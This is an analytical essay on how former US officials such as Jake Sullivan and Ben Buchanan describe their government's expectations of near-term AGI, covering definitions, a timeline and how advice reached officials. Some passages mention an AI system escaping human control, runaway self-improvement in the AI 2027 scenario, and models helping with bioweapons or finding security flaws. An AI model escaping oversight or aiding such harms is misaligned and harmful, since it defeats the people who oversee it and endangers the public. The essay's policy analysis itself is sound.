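# Former officials' accounts of how seriously governments took near-term AGI

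## Who the officials were and what they were asked about

Since early 2025, people who advised presidents and ministers on security and science have described in interviews, podcasts and books what their governments believed about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do. Their accounts raise the questions of whether governments expected such a system within a few years, and whether former advisers can answer that reliably when they are speaking from memory and have reputations to protect.

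Three Americans come up most often. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. Ben Buchanan, now a professor at Johns Hopkins, held a technology post on Sullivan's staff and served as White House special adviser for AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026). Dean Ball worked on AI in the Trump White House for a few months in 2025 and was the main drafter of its AI Action Plan. Former officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the British government have also given accounts.

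Interviewers have asked the question in different ways. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a technology podcast, asked Sullivan how "AGI pilled" he was, slang for convinced that AGI is close. The *New York Times* titled Ezra Klein's conversation with Buchanan "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". That title may overstate the officials' certainty, and much depends on what they meant by AGI.

### What counts as AGI, and what counts as soon

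The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military automation. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call the newest models AGI, describes how Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same phrase around 2001. Researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with general abilities, because "artificial intelligence" had by then come to include chess programs and spam filters.

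The term AGI caught on without an agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition is about work, a machine could meet it without having anything like a human mind, and could fail it by needing constant supervision. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans that meant, and smarter at what. 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that DeepMind grades systems on five levels, while Anthropic, another leading developer, prefers to talk about "powerful AI" and its risks.

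Definitions of AGI differ so much that the language models of 2023 meet some and fall far short of others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems on ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks on two abilities and zero on another. Yet two prominent researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) compares their view with that of Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly general system should not have to read the entire internet first.

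More evidence about what the machines can do won't necessarily settle what counts as AGI. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. The same paper points out that the big developers circulate definitions fitted to their own plans. Money has also been involved, since AGI used to be a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. After that link ended, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

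*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near to people using different definitions without saying so. Officials and those who report on them do the same. For example, two write-ups of Buchanan's conversation with Klein differ on both what he expects and when. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* says he expects AGI, in the any-cognitive-task sense, probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, says he expects "transformative AI" before the end of the decade. Readers can assume the any-cognitive-task sense unless a speaker gives another.

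"Near-term" here means within about five years of the time an official is describing, not of the interview. That is slightly longer than a presidential term. An official recalling January 2021 is talking about AGI by early 2026, and one recalling October 2024 is talking about AGI by late 2029. Five years is remote by White House standards, though it may sound close to an AI researcher. Ball put the chief of staff's horizon at about ten days.

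### The offices

Most of the American witnesses worked in or around two White House bodies. One is the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign, defence and intelligence policy. Formally, the NSC is a meeting of cabinet members chaired by the President, but people usually use the name for its staff, which the national security adviser leads and which the law limits to 200 policy officials. The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* describes how proposals reach the President through what is called the interagency process. Officials from the departments concerned first work out the details in a committee on the topic. Their departments' seconds-in-command review the committee's work, and cabinet secretaries then try to settle the remaining disputes, usually with the national security adviser presiding, before the President decides.

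The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the President on science. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023) puts its 2023 appropriation at $7.96 million, a tiny sum by federal standards. Ball, who worked there, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that OSTP has no formal power and tends to end up as the "little brother" of the National Security Council. It can, however, take charge of a draft, and whoever does that decides which of the departments' conflicting edits survive.

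An official's position affects what they can know. A staff member who drafted a paper can say what went into it and who objected, but may have known little about what the President thought of it. Sullivan was near the top and saw far more of the decisions, but AI was a fairly small part of his job for most of his four years, as Labenz noted when introducing him.

### The dates

The order of events matters for judging any memory of them, particularly for what came before ChatGPT and what came after.

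- January 2021: Biden takes office and Sullivan becomes national security adviser. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls a small group reaching the White House that year already convinced that computing power would drive progress in AI.
- 7 October 2022: the Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, announcing the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
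- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which soon becomes, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), the fastest-growing technology product in history. The chip rules are not quite eight weeks old.
- 24 October 2024: Biden issues a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) gives as its premise that frontier AI will have significant security implications "in the near future".
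- 18 January 2025: with three days left in the job, Sullivan tells Axios that the next few years will decide whether AI leads to catastrophe, a warning reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).
- 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office, and within days orders the plan that Ball will draft.
- 4 March 2025: the *New York Times* publishes Klein's interview with Buchanan. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critical account of how governments and companies use the idea of AGI, cites it by its title.
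- July 2025: the Trump White House publishes its AI Action Plan. The term AGI does not appear in it, an omission welcomed in CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank.
- August 2025: Sullivan records his interview with Labenz, a date that comes from 80000_Hours (2025), in *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*. Ball leaves the White House that summer and gives Statecraft an exit interview within weeks.
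- Late 2025 to March 2026: Buchanan talks to ChinaTalk and then speaks at Harvard. Sullivan appears in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) and in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), and Ball in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026).

Officials giving accounts in December 2026 know about developments that came after Buchanan talked to Klein in March 2025. The strongest AI systems can now work for days on their own and produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but the organisation behind one of the tests he cited said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

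### Four degrees of taking it seriously

Former officials often say that they, or their government, took AGI seriously. Sullivan said this of himself. The phrase can describe at least four different situations, which leave different kinds of evidence.

| Degree | What happened | What it might leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the claim | Someone told the official that AGI could be near | A calendar entry, a briefing paper |
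| Thought it possible | The official came to believe it could happen within a few years | Often nothing, perhaps a note or a remark from the time |
| Planned for it | Staff worked out what to do if it happened, likely or not | A scenario exercise, an options paper, a passage in a strategy |
| Committed to it | The government moved money, people or legal authority because of it | A budget line, a rule, an order |

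In an invented example, the head of an AI company spends forty minutes in May 2023 explaining to Ellen Marsh, a deputy national security adviser, why AGI could arrive by 2027. She might ask some sharp questions, thank him and go to her next meeting, which is about Ukraine. In that case, she has heard the claim. Or she might go home thinking there is perhaps a one-in-five chance he is right, and then do nothing because none of her decisions depend on it. In that case, she now thinks AGI is possible, but her colleagues can't tell.

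She might instead turn to planning, asking her staff what the United States should do if a Chinese company built AGI first and having the deputies spend an afternoon on the answer. Commitment would be persuading the President to ask for $2 billion to protect AI companies from foreign spies, by arguing that 2027 leaves no time to wait.

Two years later, a podcast host asks Marsh whether the White House believed AGI was coming. "We took it very seriously," she replies. Her answer is true in all four versions, because even in the weakest one she gave the idea forty minutes of a deputy's day, a lot of attention for something that might happen in four years. The host and most listeners will probably picture something closer to the $2 billion.

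Officials do not always move through these degrees in order. An official can think AGI quite likely without planning for it, and governments rightly plan for events they consider improbable if the damage would be great enough. A listener can therefore infer little about how likely an official thought AGI was from the term "planning assumption", which means a possibility that policy has to cope with. Sullivan himself separated planning from prediction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, where he called powerful AI in the next couple of years a distinct possibility but declined to predict it.

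Commitment is the easiest of the four to check from outside, since budgets and rules are public more often than officials' thoughts are. But the word "because" in the table means that motive matters too. The Commerce Department justified its 2022 chip rules by citing weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, and a government could want such rules for those reasons without considering AGI. The fact that a rule would have been useful if AGI were coming is therefore weak evidence that anyone wrote it for that purpose.

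When Marsh says "we", she could mean herself and two aides, the NSC staff, or the whole United States government, and a listener can't tell which. When Buchanan recalls who arrived in 2021 with firm views about computing power, he names five people, including himself. Five people can greatly influence a policy if their boss listens, but their beliefs are poor evidence of what the cabinet or the President believed.

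## What Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan say they expected

Buchanan and Sullivan worked on the same AI policies in the same White House. Asked how soon they expect AGI, Buchanan has given a forecast, while Sullivan declines to give one and talks about how a government should act when it can't tell how soon AGI will arrive.

### Buchanan's forecast

Buchanan made his forecast in the conversation with Klein, six weeks after the Biden administration ended. In Marketing AI Institute's version, he expected AGI during Trump's term, and in Lee's, he expected transformative AI before the end of the decade. The deadlines are less than two years apart, and in both versions Buchanan calls the outcome likely.

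They differ more over what would arrive. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and a system might do that while still being bad at many things people find easy. The safest reading is that in March 2025 Buchanan thought AI with enormous consequences, and perhaps full AGI, would more likely than not exist by about 2030.

The interview is decent evidence of what Buchanan thought in his last days at the White House, since few people change their views drastically in six weeks. It is much weaker evidence of what he thought in 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, and even weaker evidence of what his colleagues thought.

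The interview left Klein himself without a clear picture of what was coming. Three days after it appeared, he recorded Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025) with the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested that it start by laying people off. Klein answered that someone would first have to decide what the AI was for. He thought AI tools would be producing far more promising drug candidates within five to ten years, and that the government might then need more people in some places because someone would have to run the trials. He wanted to see "a little bit of what this AI looks like" before firing anyone to make room for it. He added that in most cases AI was not yet ready to go into the government's core systems.

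### What Buchanan has said since

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025, when he was advising Anthropic and other companies, that events had confirmed what he believed when he arrived at the White House in 2021. He said he had believed that AI would matter for national security, particularly in cyber operations and in competition with China, and that it would keep improving as developers used more computing power. These beliefs were narrower than a prediction of AGI.

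He traced that conviction to the years from 2018 to 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. He also published this view before he took office, in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article in which he urged American policymakers to worry less about data and more about computing power. The article is good evidence for this part of his account because it doesn't depend on his memory.

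But it isn't evidence that he expected AGI soon. Scaling laws describe how much a model improves at its training task (predicting text, for a language model) as its developers spend more on it. They can't be used to predict when a model will be able to run a laboratory or a ministry. In 2020, someone could have accepted Buchanan's whole argument about computing power and still thought AGI was thirty years away.

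Later in the ChinaTalk interview, the host, Jordan Schneider, asked Buchanan what he would like doctoral students to write about. Buchanan replied that one of the most important questions was how good AI would get and when. He saw no sign of progress slowing, and he pointed to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in training AI models. He considered this the best evidence so far that AI could speed up its own development. Still, he probably didn't think he knew when AGI would arrive, since he suggested the timing as a thesis topic.

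Schneider said it seemed foolhardy for a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Buchanan agreed that he would never advise a nation to do that, but said he would never advise one to give up the lead in AI either. His answer is consistent with thinking that very powerful AI is likely while wanting the country to be all right if he is wrong.

Buchanan gave no date for AGI on the technology podcast Practical AI in 2026. When the host, Chris Benson, asked whether AI was another "normal technology" like the internet or something distinct, Buchanan said it would be extraordinary, maybe one of the most significant technologies there had been, and that everything since he left the White House had confirmed this. Benson also asked how to judge whether democracies were winning. Buchanan imagined looking back in five or ten years at whoever had been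 in office and asking if they had invented the technology, put it to use and kept to their values. He evidently pictured elections and administrations carrying on much as before.

In the later interviews, Schneider and Benson mostly asked Buchanan about chips, China, cyber operations and the workings of government, so we can't conclude from them that he had dropped his forecast. They do show that he can talk for an hour about why AI matters without relying on AGI arriving by a particular date.

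Buchanan's fullest account is *The Bitter Struggle*, a book with Tantum Collins, a former director for technology and national security at the White House, with a publication date of 10 November 2026. The description from its publisher, Penguin Random House, promises scenes in which the heads of AI companies privately warn officials about their own products and cabinet secretaries argue in the Situation Room about China's access to AI technology. It also says that humanity "may soon" create systems able to outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, which is close to the standard definition of AGI. "May soon" is much weaker than "likely by January 2029", but publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so the wording is poor evidence of how confident Buchanan and Collins are.

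Collins is also one of the five people Buchanan remembers arriving in 2021 with firm views about computing power, so their matching accounts are not fully independent.

By the time the book was due, people introducing Buchanan had largely replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence". GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026), an interview from that week, advertised a discussion of what superintelligence would mean for competition between the United States and China.

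### Sullivan's planning assumption

In the summer of 2025, Sullivan told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that the country had to take seriously the possibility of transformative, powerful AI within the next couple of years and build policy around it. He added that he did not consider it inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. Some very clever people had told him that it was coming fast, and others that several things had to happen first and might take a long time.

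This answer is vaguer than it sounds, because Sullivan ruled out only certainty. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 90% would agree that it isn't inevitable, as would someone who puts it at 10%. He also didn't make clear which technology he meant. He used AGI, "powerful AI" and ASI (artificial superintelligence) more or less interchangeably, but a person might well expect AGI long before ASI.

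Sullivan said that in office he had taken the possibility of AGI very seriously, a phrase that could mean almost anything. When he talked about planning for it, he used the present tense, saying that "you have to build policy" on that basis and "I build a planning assumption". He may well have meant that he did the same as national security adviser, but he didn't say so.

In the same answer, he ranked AI among the most urgent national security issues. A few months later, in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Schneider asked him which matters he had chosen to drive personally as national security adviser, and he named industrial policy, technology and national security, relations with China, and allies. Under technology he mentioned semiconductor export controls, biotechnology, quantum computing and clean energy. He didn't mention AI by name, though the export controls were largely about AI chips.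 Even so, his answer doesn't suggest that he spent his four years in the job expecting AGI at any moment.

#### The questions he set aside

Sullivan told Labenz that he sorts the effects of AI into security, economics, society and a fourth group of "existential" questions, such as whether machines might wipe people out or create some kind of paradise for them. For the first three groups, he lists the risks and opportunities as concretely as he can, and he thinks the government should act only on those where it could do something useful. He called the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment" and said he had trouble grasping ideas like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

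Labenz replied that he took the existential worries more seriously than that. Sullivan objected that he took them seriously too, but felt less equipped to address them than, say, the cyber risks of 2025.

This conflicts somewhat with his planning assumption. Under Sullivan's procedure, the government acts where it can see something useful to do, and he couldn't see much to do about the existential questions. A government that followed it would prepare for AGI as a weapon, an employer's tool or a source of false information, but would have little ready for an AI system that escaped human control. Sullivan can fairly answer that setting aside the most extreme outcomes isn't ignoring AGI, because AGI could transform war and work without threatening humanity's survival. But those outcomes are a large part of why many people worry about AGI arriving within a few years.

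Sullivan did not dismiss the people who expect AGI soonest. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. Sullivan had read it, sent it to many people and called some of them to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was totally credible, while others were more doubtful. When asked directly, he would not rule out something like it happening in 2027.

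All of that sounds sincere and suggests that Sullivan had an open mind. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, more than two months after Sullivan left government, so his response to it doesn't show how the White House would have treated such a document in 2023.

Sullivan argued for working on nearer problems first because doing so builds "muscles". If officials learn to handle AI-assisted hacking and job losses, he said, they will be better prepared to handle an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that *AI 2027* describes. Labenz pointed out that this seemed to depend on having enough time. In his introduction to the episode, he also said that the usual tools of policy and diplomacy have little to offer in the most extreme cases.

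Labenz seems right about the fastest scenarios. Some of the preparation would still help, since a government that can test models for hacking ability would also be better at noticing a model that had begun to improve itself. But better unemployment insurance would not help much with a self-improving model, and if the intelligence explosion came in two years, most of the preparation would be unfinished. Sullivan's approach makes far more sense if AGI is five or ten years off. This may hint at what he really expects, although he insisted that he would recommend it even if *AI 2027* were right about where things were heading.

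#### Assumptions nobody had examined

Sullivan complained to ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the United States was basing its AI strategy on hidden assumptions. AGI and superintelligence might be approaching fast, or AI might improve unevenly and within limits. He said a sensible government would act differently in each case, but "I don't think we sit and work out" how confident to be in either. He wanted technologists and strategists to identify which steps would be worth taking in both cases and which would have to change as evidence came in.

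It is unclear whether he was admitting a failure of his own. He said that by "we" he meant a combination of "this government" and the big AI companies, so his complaint was at least partly about the Trump administration. He didn't say that his own White House had failed to weigh the two worlds against each other. But he didn't offer it as a model either, and he would have had good reason to mention it if he had once got the government to do this work.

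In the same interview, Sullivan described how officials responded when they did put a number on a danger. In the autumn of 2022, the most senior intelligence officials told Biden that if the Russian lines in Ukraine collapsed catastrophically and Vladimir Putin feared losing the war, there was a 50% chance that he would use tactical nuclear weapons. Sullivan and his colleagues ran exercises in the Situation Room to work through what the United States would do, how Russia would respond, and what would follow. They warned the Russians directly and asked China, among others, to press Russia too.

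Comparing this with AGI is a bit unfair. The nuclear danger might have been weeks away, it came from one man, and people who had spent their careers studying Russia made the estimate. AGI was at least a few years off, and experts disagreed widely about it. But the story shows how much a White House can do about an uncertain event once it has decided how likely it is. Sullivan had no figure to give when Labenz asked how soon he expected powerful AI.

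#### At Harvard in October 2026

Sullivan's emphasis had shifted by the time he spoke at Harvard on 5 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he put the American lead over China at about six months and credited it mostly to chips. He said China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, though smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%.

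He then warned that the most important goal might be to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither takes steps to make AI safe. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", or limiting how fast the most advanced AI develops, but he expected that the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. He called it "totally logical" for Americans to be wary of AI when the people building it had told them it might take their jobs and cause human extinction.

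In the student newspaper's account, Sullivan gives no date for AGI, and his argument didn't need one. But he spent an evening discussing how to slow frontier AI development, which someone who thought the existential questions too imponderable to work on would be unlikely to do. He seems to have come to find those questions more pressing over the previous fourteen months. If so, his views in 2026 are a poor guide to his views in office.

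The six-month figure also raises the question he had said nobody was working on. Being six months behind is a nuisance if AI improves gradually for decades, but it could matter more than anything else in the relationship if AGI is a year or two away and whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage.

### How far apart the two men are

Buchanan sounds much more convinced than Sullivan, but they could have held the same estimate. If both men privately put the chance of AGI by January 2029 at 60%, Buchanan could honestly tell Klein that it was likely, and Sullivan could honestly tell Labenz that it was a distinct possibility and far from certain. Buchanan's statement implies that his estimate was fairly high, but Sullivan could have said the same thing if he thought the chance was 15%, so we know very little about his estimate.

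This makes Buchanan's account easier to check than Sullivan's. If nothing resembling AGI exists by the end of January 2029, the forecast that Marketing AI Institute attributes to Buchanan will have been wrong. Neither outcome would disprove Sullivan's planning assumption, because he spoke only of a distinct possibility, so the only way to test it is to look for plans based on it.

Some of the difference probably comes from their jobs. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he could concentrate on AI and chips, while someone in Sullivan's job had to balance concerns that "a dork like me doesn't have to balance". A specialist has to hold a view about where the technology is going. A national security adviser hears from many specialists, many of them sure that their own subject is the urgent one, and gets used to withholding judgment.

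Sullivan and Buchanan both favor measures that would be worth taking whether or not AGI is close. Sullivan calls these "no-regrets moves" and Buchanan calls them "robustly good". One example is protecting AI companies from foreign spies, since their secrets are worth guarding even if AGI is thirty years away. Buchanan also counts the chip export controls among these measures.

Choosing policies that are right whether or not AGI is near is a sensible way to make decisions under uncertainty, and it gives officials a way to win over colleagues who think AGI is science fiction. But it also means that officials can make many decisions without settling whether they expect AGI soon. A government would reveal its beliefs through the steps it would take only if it thought AGI was near, such as preparing an emergency power to halt the training of a dangerous model.

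### Where they fall on the four degrees

Both men had clearly heard the claim that AGI might be near. By early 2025 at the latest, Buchanan thought this was much more than a possibility. By the summer of 2025, Sullivan thought it was possible. He says he took the claim very seriously while in office, so he probably thought it was possible then too.

It is harder to establish whether the Biden administration planned for AGI. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a core purpose of government is to manage tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage, and gave bioterrorism and cyberattacks as examples. He said the administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies hand over the results of their safety tests. This was planning for dangerous AI but not necessarily for AGI, because a system could help someone make a pathogen while being bad at most other things.

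He was more modest about whether the intelligence agencies had begun to reorganise around AI. He said the administration had put the question clearly and had made "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer". One reason was that the technology "wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024. An official who thought in 2023 that AGI was likely within five years might have started anyway, because large agencies take a long time to change. But he may have held that view and been unable to persuade anyone.

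The government certainly made commitments to AI in general. Buchanan estimates that it hired more than a thousand people for AI work across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. But he describes this as building the state's capacity to deal with AI, which a government would also want for chatbots and facial recognition. He doesn't claim that officials did the hiring because they expected AGI. Whether the White House committed itself to AGI in any stronger sense depends on why it imposed the chip controls and what it intended with the 2024 memorandum.

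### Did the government know?

Neither man said anything that amounts to the title of Klein's interview, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

Sullivan expressly denied that AGI was certain by 2030, and Buchanan thought it likely and later nominated its timing as a research question, so "knows" is too strong for both of them. The word also suggests that officials had secret proof, as they might have of a foreign missile programme, which is nearly the opposite of what Buchanan described on Practical AI. He said the government understood nuclear weapons and spy satellites from the inside because it had funded their early development. It did not fund modern AI in this way, so officials had to rely on the companies and researchers developing it to learn where the technology was going.

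Sullivan's and Buchanan's views also can't be attributed to the government as a whole. When Labenz asked how his views compared with those of the rest of the federal government, Sullivan said that most members of Congress still lacked urgency about AI, and that the Pentagon had brilliant people who ran into cultural and bureaucratic obstacles. Buchanan joked to Benson that his graduate students knew more about AI than Congress did. Both were describing how well their colleagues understood AI in general, which is a much lower standard than expecting AGI within four years.

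Lee adds that by March 2025 Buchanan was trying to persuade policymakers, journalists and anyone else who would listen to take the possibility of transformative AI more seriously. He would hardly have needed to if the government had already known. He may have been trying to convince the administration that had just come in, but in that case the only people with the knowledge described in the title were a few who had left the government.

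The title is partly right. By early 2025, the President's most senior advisers had heard that AGI might arrive within a few years, and at least one of the people whose job was to explain AI to them believed it. A more accurate title would have been "A Former White House Adviser Thinks A.G.I. Is Likely."

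## How information about AI reached senior officials

Sullivan told Labenz that he is not a technical expert on chips or AI. Most of the people he worked with were not experts either, so what they believed about AGI depended heavily on who explained the technology to them. In his and Buchanan's accounts, a few White House staff members and the companies building AI did most of the explaining.

### Staff who arrived convinced

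Buchanan told ChinaTalk that two events in 2020 persuaded him and others about to join the Biden administration that a hunch a few people had about computing power was right. Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which gave the hunch a mathematical basis. Then, in May, OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, which he and the others took as further evidence. The group of five he remembers from 2021 was himself, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Tantum "Teddy" Collins.

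Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he created a directorate for technology and national security "from whole cloth", and the Knight First Amendment Institute's short profile *Ben Buchanan* lists Buchanan as a former director for that subject. Sullivan also recalled having staff whose job was to think past the current crisis, and said they "had no trouble banging on my door" about matters such as chip controls. Buchanan remembers Sullivan giving his group "a lot of rope" while the rest of the world was worrying about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The two accounts match, though each man has a reason to speak well of the other.

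Buchanan lists Collins among those who arrived in 2021, but according to the biographical note for their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Collins was a director at the NSC from 2023 to 2025. Collins may have had another White House job first. Otherwise, Buchanan has merged two periods, and the early group was even smaller than he remembers.

Buchanan thinks he rose to special adviser because he was good at explaining AI, not because he knew the most about it. His audience included Biden, Sullivan and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had "to manage the entire world" and wanted "the crisp explanation".

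A brief, clear explanation has to leave things out, and qualifications are often omitted first. There's no evidence that Buchanan left out the caveat that scaling laws don't predict when AGI will arrive, but a busy listener could easily have forgotten it by the next meeting.

Officials were also poorly equipped to challenge what they heard. Buchanan advises students who want to influence policy to get closer to the technology, because so few people in government understand it. He believes he and his colleagues were right about computing power, but if they had been wrong, hardly anyone in the room could have told them so. The one put-down he recalls from a meeting had nothing to do with the technology. Someone said that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory, but the people in the meeting were dealing with practice.

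When a government relies on staff who arrive with strong views, what it learns also depends on which subjects those staff happen to care about. Jason Matheny, another White House technology official, saw this at the time. Buchanan recalls him asking how many other opportunities like the one in chips existed. Buchanan says they later found something similar in biology, but nothing as large.

### What the companies showed them

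Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he met the leaders of all the frontier AI companies. He told ChinaTalk that senior people from the companies came in, "literally in the flesh", to explain what their systems could do, where they were heading and what worried them. He considered this one of the great advantages of being in government.

In one publicly reported meeting, on 4 May 2023, the White House called in the heads of several technology companies to discuss the dangers of AI with Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials (AFP, *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers*, 2023). This confirms that company heads spoke to senior officials about risk, but not that anyone discussed AGI or gave a date for it. The private warnings promised in the publisher's description of Buchanan and Collins's book would be more informative, particularly if the book says who gave them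 and when.

The AI companies that informed officials may have had a commercial interest in impressing them. A company that convinces the White House that its product will soon transform the world may find it easier to get government contracts, visas for its engineers and permits for its power stations. Even a warning such as "our next model could help someone build a bioweapon" is also a claim about how capable that model will be. Still, warnings seem more trustworthy than boasts because they invite regulation, which companies usually dislike.

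An official who met the heads of all the leading AI companies could come away with a lopsided picture even if they were all honest. People who thought in 2018 that AGI was fifty years away were unlikely to devote their careers to building it, so the heads of these companies were always going to be people who expected rapid progress.

Other businesses argued for different policies. Buchanan said that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, was unhappy with the administration's policies, and that lobbying by companies was a very large part of how the government makes decisions. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, told Sullivan that a national security adviser's job should include considering the benefits of having other countries run American AI applications on American technology, as well as the dangers of AI. Sullivan described this to Axios in January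 2025, while still in office, and called it "a very fair point".

Buchanan says the AI companies were the first to point out that federal scientists knew more than they did about biological weapons, and wanted a lot of help. He gives this as a reason for creating the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in late 2023 that tested advanced models.

An institute like that can check some of what companies tell officials, such as whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but not whether AGI will arrive by 2028. It didn't exist for most of Biden's first three years, when officials were forming their views. Its value depends on its independence, which is again in question. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's current AI safety centre to report to it informally.

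#### Demonstrations

Labenz asked Sullivan whether it helped to show politicians frightening demonstrations, such as a chatbot assisting with a bioweapon. Sullivan replied that demonstrations had "definitely made an impression on me", from early in his time as national security adviser. He could follow a description of what a language model did, but seeing it live had "a different kind of impact". He doubted that demonstrations would be enough for Congress, which he expected to act only after AI had real-world effects, such as displacing workers in important industries.

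His reaction is easy to believe, and his successors seem to have had a similar one. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Trump White House had set out to free AI from government constraints, but began preparing to act as a gatekeeper for new models after Anthropic's Mythos and others proved extraordinarily good at finding security flaws.

A demonstration is better evidence than a description because the system has to work. But the presenter chooses the task and has usually practised it. Someone who watches a model write a working program in thirty seconds doesn't learn how many of the next ten programs would fail, and learns even less about what models will do in three years. Sullivan didn't say what he had seen or who had shown it to him, so we can't tell whether it was evidence about AGI or only about what language models could already do.

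### Secret information and open information

Sullivan told ChinaTalk that the government's biggest weakness in using information was valuing classified material over unclassified, "because we somehow think it's more special". He said that people learn what is going on from unclassified information, especially in technology.

Important evidence about AI was public. Anyone with an internet connection could read the scaling-laws paper, so an official who waited for AI to appear in an intelligence briefing would have heard about it later than a graduate student who read published research. Officials had good reason to prefer secret information when they were trying to find out about a Soviet missile, because the Soviet Union was hiding it.

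Open sources were also limited. The companies publish only some of their research, and they may use their best models internally for months before anyone outside can try them. Officials who wanted to know about those models mostly had to ask the companies, so they again depended on briefings.

Buchanan describes a different obstacle in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Many people there, he says, would respond to talk of AI by pointing out that they had worked on it for years and had funded a lot of AI research in the 1980s. This was true, but most of that work had little to do with large language models. People who think they already know a subject are less likely to look for news about it. Buchanan admits that he never worked in the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. He also names several intelligence leaders who "got it", including Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence,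 by which he seems to mean that they saw AI roughly as he did.

### Officials who rarely used the tools

Few officials had the chance to form their own impressions of AI by using it at work. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for "basically the whole time" he was in the White House, AI tools were not accessible on government computers, even on unclassified networks. He and his colleagues tried to improve access, with modest results. Since leaving, he has had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, criticize his drafts as an aggressive editor would.

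Labenz had heard much the same from people in both the Biden and Trump administrations. He told Sullivan that, as far as he knew, the White House still had no ChatGPT or anything similar in the summer of 2025. Staff were apparently running research queries at home and trying to memorise the results before returning to work. This account is second-hand, but Sullivan didn't dispute it, replying, "Yeah, it's a disconnect." Sullivan said he was now more than an avid user of AI tools but had used them much less as national security adviser, even though he was working on AI every day. He attributed this to the government's slowness in adopting new technology and to legal difficulties, particularly with classified systems.

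This is one of the more believable things either man has said, because it is mildly embarrassing. In October 2024, Sullivan told officers and officials that everyone in national security had to get much better at using AI. He has since said that nobody can lead effectively on AI without using it effectively, a standard his own White House would have struggled to meet.

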